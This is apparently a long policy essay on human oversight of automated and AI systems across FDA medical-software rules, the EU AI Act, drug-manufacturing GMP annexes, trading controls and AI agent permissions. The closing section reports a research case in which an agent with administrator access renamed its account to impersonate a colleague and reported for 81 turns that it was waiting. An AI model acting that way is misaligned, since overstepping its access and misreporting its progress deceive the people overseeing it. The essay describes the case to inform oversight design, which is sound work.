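For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients. It should also specify the input data, how to obtain them and the quality required. It should describe in plain language the method behind the recommendations, the data the developer relied on and the results of clinical validation studies, so that doctors can judge whether these apply to their own patients. For each patient, the output should include the relevant facts and flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data. The most important information should come first, with further detail available, so that the doctor isn't overloaded.

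FDA applies this strictly in its examples. One program uses an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. FDA considers it a device because the doctor can't tell which parts of the record it uses, whether the developer kept the development and validation data separate, or which variables influenced the recommendation. A program that ranks cancer drugs can fall outside the device rules if it identifies the full reports of the studies behind the list and shows which studies best match the patient.

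Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. FDA links this to automation bias, which it says increases under time pressure. It doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against a tool that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, unless the tool predicts an event within the next 24 hours, in which case it intends to regulate it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical, so developers whose tools fall between these two cases have to guess.

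The time limit is sensible, but a doctor who has time to review a recommendation may still not do so. The guidance mostly covers what the doctor can see. It mentions usability testing only as something developers "may need" in some cases to check whether their design meets the fourth criterion. A program could therefore display everything on FDA's list and avoid the device rules because its users can review its recommendations, even if they rarely do.

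FDA made the January changes without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call this unusual for revisions that are more than minor. They quote the FDA commissioner's stated aim to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

### A new algorithm behind the same screen

Software that does count as a device may still reach the market without new user test results. Lenz writes in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026) that FDA has requested human factors information in some submissions for years, but that it wasn't always clear which devices needed testing. The guidance of May 2026, which FDA has applied since 1 August, sorts submissions into three categories. Category 1 submissions need only a conclusion and a short summary. Category 2 submissions also need an explanation of why test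 data are unnecessary, and Category 3 submissions need a full report with a validation test.

One of FDA's examples closely resembles the bowel software. A company changes the detection algorithm in its cleared program for finding lesions in the digestive tract, but leaves the screen, users, instructions and training as they were. Fiala and Maiorana place this in Category 1. In their two-paragraph sample text for the submission, the company concludes that people can use the device without serious use errors, and explains that it is providing no additional human factors test data because the interface has not changed. The sample doesn't mention any test of how doctors respond when the new algorithm is wrong.

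This treats the interface as only what appears on the screen, which is too narrow for AI. Suppose the old algorithm tended to miss very small growths, and doctors learned to look for those themselves. The new one finds the small growths but misses more of the flat ones. It may be more accurate overall, but the doctors' habits no longer match its weaknesses. Accuracy studies, which belong in a different part of the submission, wouldn't reveal this unless they included doctors.

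The categories determine what a company sends to FDA, not how well it should test. Fiala and Maiorana confirmed this when a manufacturer asked whether a Category 1 device must meet the same validation testing standard as a similar Category 3 device. So the company may well have relevant results in its own files, but an outsider can't tell from the submission.

Even when a change affects critical tasks, the guidance may let a company avoid a new test. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*, reports that the company can instead submit a rationale with objective evidence that its existing risk controls still work. For an AI system, that evidence could come from a short test with doctors that deliberately includes the new version's typical mistakes.

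### The human-AI team and monitoring after release

In 2021, FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles for machine learning in medical devices. One principle asks developers to focus on how the human and the AI perform as a team, rather than on the model alone. More specific guidance is taking a long time. FDA published a draft on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions* (Henry and Forton, 2026) describes the draft's human factors advice as fairly extensive and detailed. FDA put the final version on its lower-priority "B-list" for fiscal 2026. AI guidance is again among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

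The draft also covers monitoring after release. Michelle Tarver, who heads FDA's device centre, told MedTech Dive that models can drift, or become less accurate over time, and that bias and invented outputs can also affect patients. Monitoring matters more now that companies can change their products more freely. Under final guidance from August 2025, a manufacturer can ask FDA to approve a plan for future changes to an AI device, then make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). If the manufacturer tracks only accuracy, it won't notice that doctors have stopped catching the model's errors.

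Generative AI, which produces text and can follow a patient through a whole hospital stay, makes oversight harder to test because one wrong output can lead to others. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) examined this by having AI systems work through 300 cases step by step. The researchers then returned to the first error in each run that called for action. From that point, the system received no feedback, a bare instruction to reconsider, or a correction that explained the problem and the right action.

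Of 150 errors that physicians had rated, rejection alone resolved 24.8% and full correction resolved 73.6%. However, new and potentially unsafe elements appeared after 30.2% of the corrections and 19.7% of the rejections. A "reject" button may therefore satisfy an override requirement but still leave most errors in place if the system continues with the case. A doctor who writes a full correction also has to check the next few steps.

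In the experiment, the errors were pointed out to the systems, so it doesn't measure how often doctors would have noticed them. On that question, Chen and colleagues cite a real deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations ended up in the final clinical records.

In an August 2026 discussion paper, FDA asked for views on generative AI devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's two scales for assessing risk: how independently a device acts, and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. On those scales, a program that places clinical orders by itself would rank as higher risk than one that drafts them for a doctor. But if the doctor signs every draft without reading it, the two programs are equally independent in practice, and only a test with users would show this.

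### How device law and the AI Act fit together

In the EU, a medical device with AI can fall under both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. The Act treats it as high-risk if the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and if device law requires an independent body to assess the device before sale. The Act allows the manufacturer to combine the tests and documents it requires with those the manufacturer already prepares under device law.

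Human oversight fits into the existing risk file fairly easily. VDE describes it as a risk control that the provider must implement and verify within its risk management, and assess in the technical documentation. For the bowel software, the risk analysis can list "the doctor accepts a wrong result" as a use error, and a simulated examination in which the software is made to miss something can verify the control. The same test could then help show that the device meets both the Medical Device Regulation's rule on use errors and Article 14 of the AI Act.

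The overlap is incomplete, however, because a test with 15 rested doctors can't establish that a particular hospital gives its doctors the support the AI Act requires, such as enough time to look beyond the marks.

ISO 14971 also covers only injury and damage to health, property and the environment, not fundamental rights. A scheduling tool that gave patients from one district later appointments for minor complaints might discriminate against them without injuring anyone. A manufacturer that relied only on its ISO 14971 file could overlook this, so it would need to add such harms to the analysis.

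## Drug manufacturing: signatures, audit trails and human review of model outputs

A drug factory has to get every batch right, but its laboratory can test only a sample of the tablets in each one. Anyone judging the rest has to rely on records of how the factory made them. Good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules therefore cover in detail who checks these records, how they sign them and how an inspector can tell whether someone changed them later. European regulators are now extending these rules to AI models.

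### Signatures with a stated meaning

The American rules on electronic signatures, known as Part 11, date from 1997. FDA (2024) requires a signed record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. The meaning matters if something goes wrong, because a supervisor who signed as the reviewer of a batch record can't say later that the signature only confirmed receipt.

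Other controls tie the signature to one person and one record. The company must verify an employee's identity before issuing a signature and may never reassign it. Unless the system uses biometrics, signing requires at least two components, such as a user name and a password. The software must link the signature to the record so that nobody can move the signature to another record by ordinary means. Where appropriate, the software must enforce the order of steps, for example by blocking the reviewer's signature until the operator has signed.

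An inspector can test all of this, for example by trying to sign out of order. But a valid signature doesn't prove that the signer read the record. When someone signs several records in one session, Part 11 requires both components only for the first signature. The rest need just one, such as the password. A supervisor could validly sign 40 batch records in five minutes.

The EU counterpart is the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the part of the EU's GMP guidelines that covers computerised systems. Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, published a draft revision in July 2025. Under the draft, the software prompts signers for the meaning of their signature where applicable. It must also either block later changes to a signed record or show the changed record as unsigned.

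### Audit trails that somebody has to read

A laboratory analyst could test a sample, get a result outside the permitted range, delete it and repeat the test until the sample passes. The final report would show a genuine signature and a passing result. Only the audit trail, the protected record of who did or changed what and when, would reveal the earlier tests. Alstrup (2024), a Danish medicines inspector, compares records from a system without a validated audit trail to notes written with a pencil that has a rubber on the end.

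Part 11 requires the system to generate the audit trail automatically, preserve earlier entries when someone changes a record, and keep the trail available to FDA. It doesn't require the company to read the trail. The EU's 2011 annex requires audit trails to be "regularly reviewed" but doesn't specify how often, how thoroughly or by whom, so an analyst who skimmed their own entries once a year could arguably comply.

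The 2025 draft is much more specific. The reviewer must not be directly involved in the work and must follow a written procedure that sets out what to look at and when. The review must happen before the batch is released, unless the company can justify the risk of finding a problem later. Reading every entry may not be effective, so reviewers should focus on signs of trouble, such as repeated tests and omissions, and check the reasons people gave for their changes. These requirements go further than the AI Act's logging duties.

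The draft also requires a user who acknowledges a critical alarm to add a comment explaining why. Someone must periodically review the alarm log to check whether authorised users responded in time and took appropriate action.

However, a colleague can sign off an audit-trail review as carelessly as a supervisor can sign a batch record. The draft suggests simulated tests, which could include fake phishing emails, to check whether cybersecurity training has worked. It suggests no similar test for audit-trail reviewers, but a company could plant an unexplained change in a practice system and see who notices.

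### One named person for each batch

In the EU, the last step in this chain is for a Qualified Person to certify each batch. Annex 16 of the GMP guidelines makes this person responsible for ensuring that the batch complies with GMP and the product's marketing authorisation. Under the 2011 version of Annex 11, release software must let only Qualified Persons certify a batch, and must use an electronic signature to record who certified it.

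Every batch has an identifiable Qualified Person with the authority to refuse it, whereas the AI Act leaves each deployer to decide who has that authority. Because no one can personally watch an entire production run, Annex 16 lets Qualified Persons rely on checks by others, provided they have continuing assurance that this reliance is well founded. The draft revision of Annex 11 would also require audit-trail reviews that directly affect release to be available to them when they certify the batch. Even then, a Qualified Person may not be able to tell from the completed reviews which reviewers looked carefully.

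American law gives the corresponding task to a company's quality unit. FDA's warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2 April 2026) concerns a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs that told inspectors it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. FDA cited the company for failing to review these documents. The quality unit had also failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before the products were released. If the company resumes production with AI's help, an authorised member of the quality unit must review and clear any AI output.

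Purolea is an extreme case. Inspectors found insects and leaves in the facility, and the company released products without testing them for microbes, so its paperwork might have been poor even without AI. The letter is weak evidence of how well careful manufacturers check AI output, but it illustrates a problem that could affect them too. Purolea had not validated its production process, which the law requires, and said its AI agent had never mentioned the requirement. A reviewer can correct a false sentence in a document, but will notice a missing step only if they already know it should be there.

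Enforcement in this area is still rare. The Purolea letter was the fourth from FDA to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026).

A quality unit also needs the power to stop production. *FDA warns drugmakers in India, China and the US for GMP issues*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes a letter to another firm whose quality unit could not fully exercise its authority. FDA had already cited that firm in August 2023 for similar violations. Signatures from such a unit are weak evidence of oversight, because its staff may not have been free to withhold them.

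### A model that inspects vials

The inspectors published a new annex on AI, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, along with the revised Annex 11. It applies to models in critical uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are both static, meaning they don't keep learning during use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input.

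Suppose a company wants a camera system to inspect glass vials of an injectable drug for cracks, particles and loose stoppers, which trained inspectors have done by eye. Under the draft, an expert in the process first describes the vials and defects the model will encounter, including rare ones, and divides them into subgroups where relevant, for example by type of defect. The expert also sets the acceptance criteria. The description and the criteria both need approval before acceptance testing starts.

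The model's acceptance criteria must be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces, so the company has to know how well its inspectors perform. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that most organisations have never measured this. Suppose this company measures it by mixing 500 defective vials with sound ones, and its inspectors find 460 of the defective vials, or 92%.

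The test images must be new to the model. If the company splits them off from a larger collection before training, the developers must never have had access to them. The images stay in one protected place with an audit trail, and nobody may keep copies elsewhere. Staff who have seen them may not train the same model. If a company is too small to keep these roles apart, someone who has seen the images may work on the training only alongside a colleague who hasn't.

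During the test, the system records which features led to each result, for example with a heat map that highlights part of the image. Someone reviews these features before the company approves the test results. The heat map might show that the model reacts to a reflection from the lamp instead of the crack. Such a model could score well in the test but do worse after someone changes the bulb.

The system also logs a confidence score for each result. If the score is very low, the company should consider having the model return "undecided" instead of a prediction. In this example, an operator then examines the image. Suppose the model rejects 400 of the 500 defective vials, returns "undecided" for 70 and wrongly accepts 30. How the company counts the 70 undecided vials determines whether the model performs as well as the inspectors.

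| What counts as a catch | Defective vials caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's own rejections | 400 of 500 | 80% |
| Rejections and every undecided vial | 470 of 500 | 94% |
| Rejections and the undecided vials that an operator rejects, if the operator finds 60 of the 70 | 460 of 500 | 92% |

The draft doesn't specify which count to use. The second gives the best result, but it assumes that the operator never makes a mistake. The third measures what would leave the factory, and the company can use it to set a target for the operator as well as the model. To match the old process, the operator has to catch at least 60 of the 70 defective vials that the model refers, or about 86%.

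Testing on 500 defective vials still leaves some uncertainty. If the model and operator together catch 92% of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 94%. If only 40 of the vials are cracked and the model and operator catch 36 of those, the interval for cracks runs from about 77% to 96%. The draft requires every subgroup to be large enough for "adequate statistical confidence" but gives no number.

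Suppose the company now uses the system on a batch of 50,000 vials, of which 100 are defective. At the same rates, the model rejects 80 of these, refers 14 to the operator and accepts 6. If it also refers about 1% of the sound vials, the operator receives about 513 images, of which only one in 37 shows a defect. An operator who finds 12 of the 14 lets two defective vials through. Another six leave the factory without the operator seeing them, because the model wrongly accepted them with high confidence.

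Each step can leave a record:

| Step | Who acts | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Define the task and the acceptance criteria | Process expert | Approved description and criteria |
| Test the model | Testers separate from the developers | Results, confidence scores, heat maps and access log |
| Inspect the batch | Model | Image, result, confidence score and model version |
| Decide the unclear cases | Operator | Name, time, decision and reason |
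| Review the audit trail | Colleague who did not take part | Findings and follow-up |
| Release the batch | Qualified Person | Electronic signature |

The draft calls for confidence scores only during testing, so logging them in production would be the company's choice. Logging them would let a colleague check whether the operator becomes less careful with particular kinds of image. The times are useful too. If the operator decided all 513 cases in ten minutes, just over a second per image, the colleague would have good reason to re-examine some of them.

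After launch, the company must regularly monitor the model's performance and check that the vials still resemble those in the test. It must also assess whether any change to the model, the system or the process, such as a new glass supplier, calls for a new test.

### Less testing of the model, more monitoring of the person

Two clauses of the draft deal with human-in-the-loop use and apply where a model gives input to a person's decision and the company has put less effort into testing the model. The description of the intended use must include the operator's responsibility. The company must keep records, and it should monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". A person may have to review or test every output, depending on the risk and how much the company has tested the model.

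This is a sensible way to treat human oversight, because the company would have to collect evidence of how well the operator performs. "Consistent" is a weak criterion, though, because an operator who accepts every vial is consistent. The company would also need to measure the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the operator detects and corrects. The clauses apply only where the company has tested the model less, so they may not cover the operator in the vial example, whose model went through the full test. That operator would still fall under the general GMP rules on qualified staff.

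A more basic problem with the trade is that some errors, like the loan model's slight bias against one district, don't show in any single output. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A client had built an AI tool that read reports of production problems and proposed a risk level for each. Each classification looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. Then a periodic review comparing the sites found that the tool had always rated one site's problems as low or medium risk.

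That site packaged medicines, but the model had been trained on data from one that made sterile medicines. It gave problems a lower score when it didn't find words such as "sterile", and some of those problems should have been rated high risk. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, so it can't show how common such failures are. More signatures wouldn't have helped here, but other parts of the draft annex might have. The annex gives geographical site as an example of a subgroup to test separately, and it requires companies to monitor whether new inputs still fit the model's intended use. The two clauses would let a company reduce these tests of the model if a person makes the final decision.

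Drapeau proposes testing the person and the model together, and points out that drug factories already do something similar. To check a sterile filling line, they run it with a nutrient liquid in place of the drug while operators carry out their normal interventions. If microbes grow in the liquid, the whole process fails, whether the cause was the room or an operator's technique. For AI, he would qualify a reviewer only for a particular system, version and task, and reassess the qualification when any of these changes. The test would check whether the reviewer can catch specific failures, such as an invented reference, under realistic time pressure.

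### The dispute over generative AI

Under the draft, companies should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications. They may use these models for other work, such as drafting training material, if qualified people take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

The public consultation ended in October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments on Annex 22, according to EMA's (2026) notes of a February meeting. At that meeting, industry associations asked for more flexibility, possibly allowing language models in critical uses under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators replied that they had no position yet on these points.

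Industry has a reasonable argument against making determinism the test. A deterministic model can make the same mistake on every vial, while GMP already accepts processes that vary, including biological tests and human judgement. Drapeau makes the point about variability too, but he also identifies four controls in the draft that are hard to apply to a language model:

- A company can't prove that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen.
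- A model's explanation of its answer may not describe how it produced that answer.
- A model can assign a high probability to a false statement, so it may not return "undecided" when it should.
- A supplier can change a model that runs on its own servers without the manufacturer noticing.

Two of these have partial solutions. The draft allows companies to collect test data after training, so a manufacturer could test the model on reports that its staff wrote after the supplier released it. The manufacturer could also run a fixed version of an openly available model on its own computers. The problems with explanations and confidence are harder to solve and matter more for oversight. In the vial example, the confidence score determines which cases reach the operator. If that score is unreliable, the company may need someone to check every output without a trustworthy explanation to help them.

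EMA held a workshop on these questions on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open first day and a closed second day for the drafting group. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) lists the questions it sent to experts. Several concern guardrails, which are technical measures that block or flag bad outputs. EMA asked how much human-in-the-loop oversight companies would still need with guardrails, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI whatever the guardrails and oversight.

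EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to lead speakers from EFPIA, which represents large drug companies, and two industry professional associations, PDA and ISPE, though academics and regulators were also invited. The agenda allotted 35 minutes to human oversight and accountability, plus 20 for questions. The speakers know how factories work, but their organizations' members also want permission to use these models. EMA should give particular weight to any measurements the speakers supplied of how often reviewers catch a language model's errors.

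In February, EMA expected to publish the final text by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, gives early 2027. Drapeau reports that the inspectors planned to send the text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. Annex 22 was still a consultation draft when Bhandari's article appeared on 4 November, so the exclusion of generative AI from critical uses remains the published position but is not yet a final rule.

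## Trading systems and AI agents: limits and stop functions for fast systems

A trading system may send thousands of orders in the time it takes someone to read one, so a person cannot approve each order the way a Qualified Person signs for each finished batch at a drug factory. Financial regulators instead let these systems act alone within limits that people set beforehand, and require firms to watch the trading and be able to stop it. Baum and Laux count this as human-on-the-loop oversight.

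### What the EU requires of a trading firm

MiFID II's requirement for "effective" controls is about as open-ended as the AI Act's. A&O Shearman's *ESMA announces intention to publish guidance on algorithmic pre-trade controls* summarises the required results: trading systems must be resilient, have enough capacity, stay within appropriate limits and not send incorrect orders. But finance also has a second layer of binding law, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which translates the requirement into named functions, most of which an inspector could test.

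| Control | What it must do | What the firm chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Block or cancel orders outside a set price range | The range for each instrument |
| Maximum order value and volume | Keep uncommonly large orders out of the market | What counts as uncommonly large |
| Message limit | Prevent an excessive number of new, changed or cancelled orders | The number |
| Execution throttle | Disable the system after a strategy has run a set number of times | The number, and who may switch the system back on |
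| Real-time alert | Appear within five seconds of the event | How to recognise unexpected trading |
| Kill function | Immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders | The policy for using it |
| Annual self-assessment | Review the algorithms, the approval process and the emergency plans | How to design the tests |

The first four controls work without anyone watching. If the software blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, the risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. The firm may override a block in this way only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances.

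The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that doesn't report to that trader both monitor the trading as it happens. The five-second deadline applies to the software that raises the alert. The people who receive the alert must respond "in a timely manner", with no fixed time limit. This is understandable because nobody can promise to diagnose a fault by a deadline, but the automatic limits therefore have to contain the damage until someone has worked out what is happening.

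The kill function can cancel faulty orders and leave the rest alone only if the firm's records show which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. It can't cancel orders that have already been executed, so the firm still holds any shares it has bought. The firm must also be able to shut a system down without causing disorder in the market, a requirement close to the safe state in the draft AI oversight standard.

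Once a year, the firm's risk management function writes a validation report. Internal audit checks it, if the firm has an internal audit function, and senior management approves it. The firm must also test whether its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. These requirements are much more specific than anything in Article 14 of the AI Act. But the firm sets its own limits and assesses itself, so it can have every control on the list and still set a limit far too high.

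### The American rule and the chief executive's certificate

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule's text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker's controls to be "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take a customer or the whole firm over a pre-set credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that look wrong in price or size or seem to be duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so customers can't loosen them.

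The rule has no alert deadline and doesn't mention a kill function, but it requires the chief executive to certify every year that the controls and procedures comply. Unlike a Qualified Person, who certifies one batch at a time, the chief executive certifies a whole system of controls and has to rely on what other people say about it.

### Knight Capital, 2012

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a software installation error at a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code in its order router, the program that splits large orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician forgot to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

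That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and didn't retest the function. The new code reused the setting that used to switch Power Peg on. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server therefore ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders even after enough shares had been traded.

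While processing 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion in unwanted holdings and about $3.15 billion in short positions (shares it had sold without owning them). It eventually lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. Knight averaged nearly 1,500 trades a second, so an alert that met the European five-second deadline would have arrived after more than 7,000 trades.

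Knight's systems had produced warnings before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, they sent 97 e-mails to a group of employees, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that a procedure for including them in the firm's monitoring could have prevented the incident.

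Once trading began, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight hadn't connected that limit to the software that sent orders, so exceeding it had no effect. The monitoring screen raised no alarms and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy.

Most of Knight's other controls checked orders before they reached the router, but this fault was inside it. One price limit applied to the router's orders, but it didn't cover these 212 because customers had sent them before the market opened, for the day's first auction. A simple comparison of the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have caught the error within moments.

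The staff then tried to fix the fault while the system was still trading. They made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for when its technicians should disconnect a faulty system. The ability to stop a system is of little use if the people on duty don't know to stop it before looking for the cause.

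Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate in March 2012. The SEC found it defective because, through a drafting error, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. More seriously, the staff who carried out the reviews behind it had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Some employees thought the written procedures required them to evaluate the controls, while others thought they only had to note that the controls existed.

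In October 2011, a Knight trading desk used leftover test data for live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The accident could have prompted a broader review, but Knight fixed only that system and added an item to a checklist. After its much larger loss in 2012, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013).

### Citigroup's London desk, 2022

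At Citigroup the software was working largely as intended, and the mistake was a person's. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value in dollars. The result was a basket worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, traces what happened to it:

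| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by size limits in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

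Automatic controls and rejections held back about 94% of the value, but the rest was still 24 times the intended sale. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The trader checked the total before proceeding. But a data feed was down, and the field that normally shows the value of a basket used a price of −1 instead of the real price of about $7,684. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the same screen had the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

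A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's supervisor of large financial firms, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss together with one click, without scrolling. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing data, it showed only that the value could not be found.

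This pop-up doesn't fully explain the error, because a second box followed it. The second box showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion. That was more than 3,000 times the intended amount, but the trader still clicked "OK". Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design* suggests that the interface may have trained people over time to override warnings. If so, a better layout on the day might not have helped much.

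A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the firm didn't introduce one in London until 11 days after the incident, with a limit of $4 billion. That would catch a repeat of this error, but a trader who entered $3 billion instead of $58 million would still get past it. A hard block has to allow the largest legitimate trade, so smaller mistakes need other controls, such as the limit for each stock in a basket, which Citigroup also cut from $2 billion to $250 million.

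Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had weakened this control in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, by raising the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the threshold again until after the incident.

The staff assigned to real-time monitoring also failed to help. The usual team was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the order. That desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders within six seconds and didn't escalate them. As prices fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out what was moving the market. A second monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team e-mailed about the incident 20 minutes after it ended and followed up four hours later.

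The trader found the error at 09:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had booked a related trade. Cancelling took several attempts and succeeded at 09:10:30, almost 14 minutes after selling began. The selling algorithm was spreading the orders over the day, and if it had sent them all at once, the trader would have been much too late.

The two regulators fined Citigroup about £27.8 million and £33.9 million. 11KBW (2024) notes that this was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The authority had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018, and the firm's own auditors had warned it too. Citigroup reviewed its thresholds every year and required their owners to justify each one. However, an external review in 2022 found that the firm had recorded one threshold wrongly and hadn't documented some of the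 order system's controls. Citigroup had also tested each of its systems separately and never followed an order through all of them.

### When a person approves what software has decided

The trader in London approved the order twice, but human approval doesn't stop trading from being algorithmic in the view of ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) counts trading as algorithmic if software determines the price, timing or quantity of an order, even if a trader has to authorise every order before it goes out. Software that only points out an opportunity to a trader is exempt, as long as the execution isn't algorithmic either.

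The briefing is not binding, but it gives national supervisors a common reading of the rules. ESMA (2026) says the briefing also covers artificial intelligence because firms now use it so widely in trading. For example, firms should consider new tests after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component. They should also watch for small adjustments that gradually add up to a large one. If a firm uses another company's algorithm, the contract should let the firm suspend it without that company's consent.

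An AI agent that chose the size of a trade would therefore fall under these rules, even if a person approved the trade. Most agents do other kinds of work, and no regulation lists the limits for that work.

### Permissions, prompts and budgets for AI agents

An AI agent is software in which a model chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as a browser, a database or an e-mail account. Suppose the bank from the earlier examples uses one to collect missing documents from loan applicants. The bank could give it permission rules like these:

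| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read the applicant's file | Allowed |
| Send the applicant a standard reminder | Allowed once a week |
| Buy a report from a credit agency | Allowed up to €50 a day in total |
| Write to the applicant's employer | Ask a loan officer first |
| Change a score or delete a document | Blocked |

The weekly reminder and the daily budget work like order limits in trading. The ban on changing scores is a hard block. Before it sends a letter to an employer, the agent shows an approval prompt and waits for the officer's answer. The bank could also add an escalation rule that makes the agent hand over the case if, say, an applicant disputes a debt.

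An approval prompt holds an agent's next step until someone approves it, but it can turn into something like Citigroup's soft blocks if the officer who approves the step also gave the agent the task and wants it finished. Under European trading rules, a trader who wants to release a blocked order needs the risk management function to verify it. A bank could require similar verification for the few agent actions that would do the most harm.

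It is also hard to decide how much each approval prompt should cover. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to "investigate the failed deployment". To carry out this harmless-sounding task, the agent may read files, use passwords, open network connections and change settings. A person who approves the task as a whole doesn't know which of these actions they have allowed. If the agent instead asks about every step, the person has to answer a long series of prompts, which is similar to facing the list of 711 warnings.

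Sharma and Shah propose an architecture that checks an agent's authority before it acts, because the agent may already have done harm by the time a filter examines its final output. An agent that delegates work to another can't pass on more authority than it has, and the system records who delegated what. Trading firms need a similar record to use their kill function selectively. The architecture also uses a measure of confidence to decide whether the agent should continue, try again, escalate to a person or stop.

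This design has no test results, and its last part is the least certain. Drapeau's doubts about language models' confidence scores apply here too, since an agent that is confidently wrong wouldn't escalate. It would be safer to tie escalation to facts that other software can check, such as the recipient of a message or the amount of a payment.

### How agents fail

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) retell a case that shows a numerical limit may achieve little. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then download it and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing downloaded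 and the account still under the wrong name.

In that time, the agent made only two changes outside itself, renaming an account and sending a message. No sensible cap on the number or cost of actions would have stopped either. A permission rule barring agents from user administration would have, if the bank or company had thought to set one. The 81 turns of waiting are easier to catch, because a limit on repeated steps, like the execution throttle in trading, would have ended the run much sooner.

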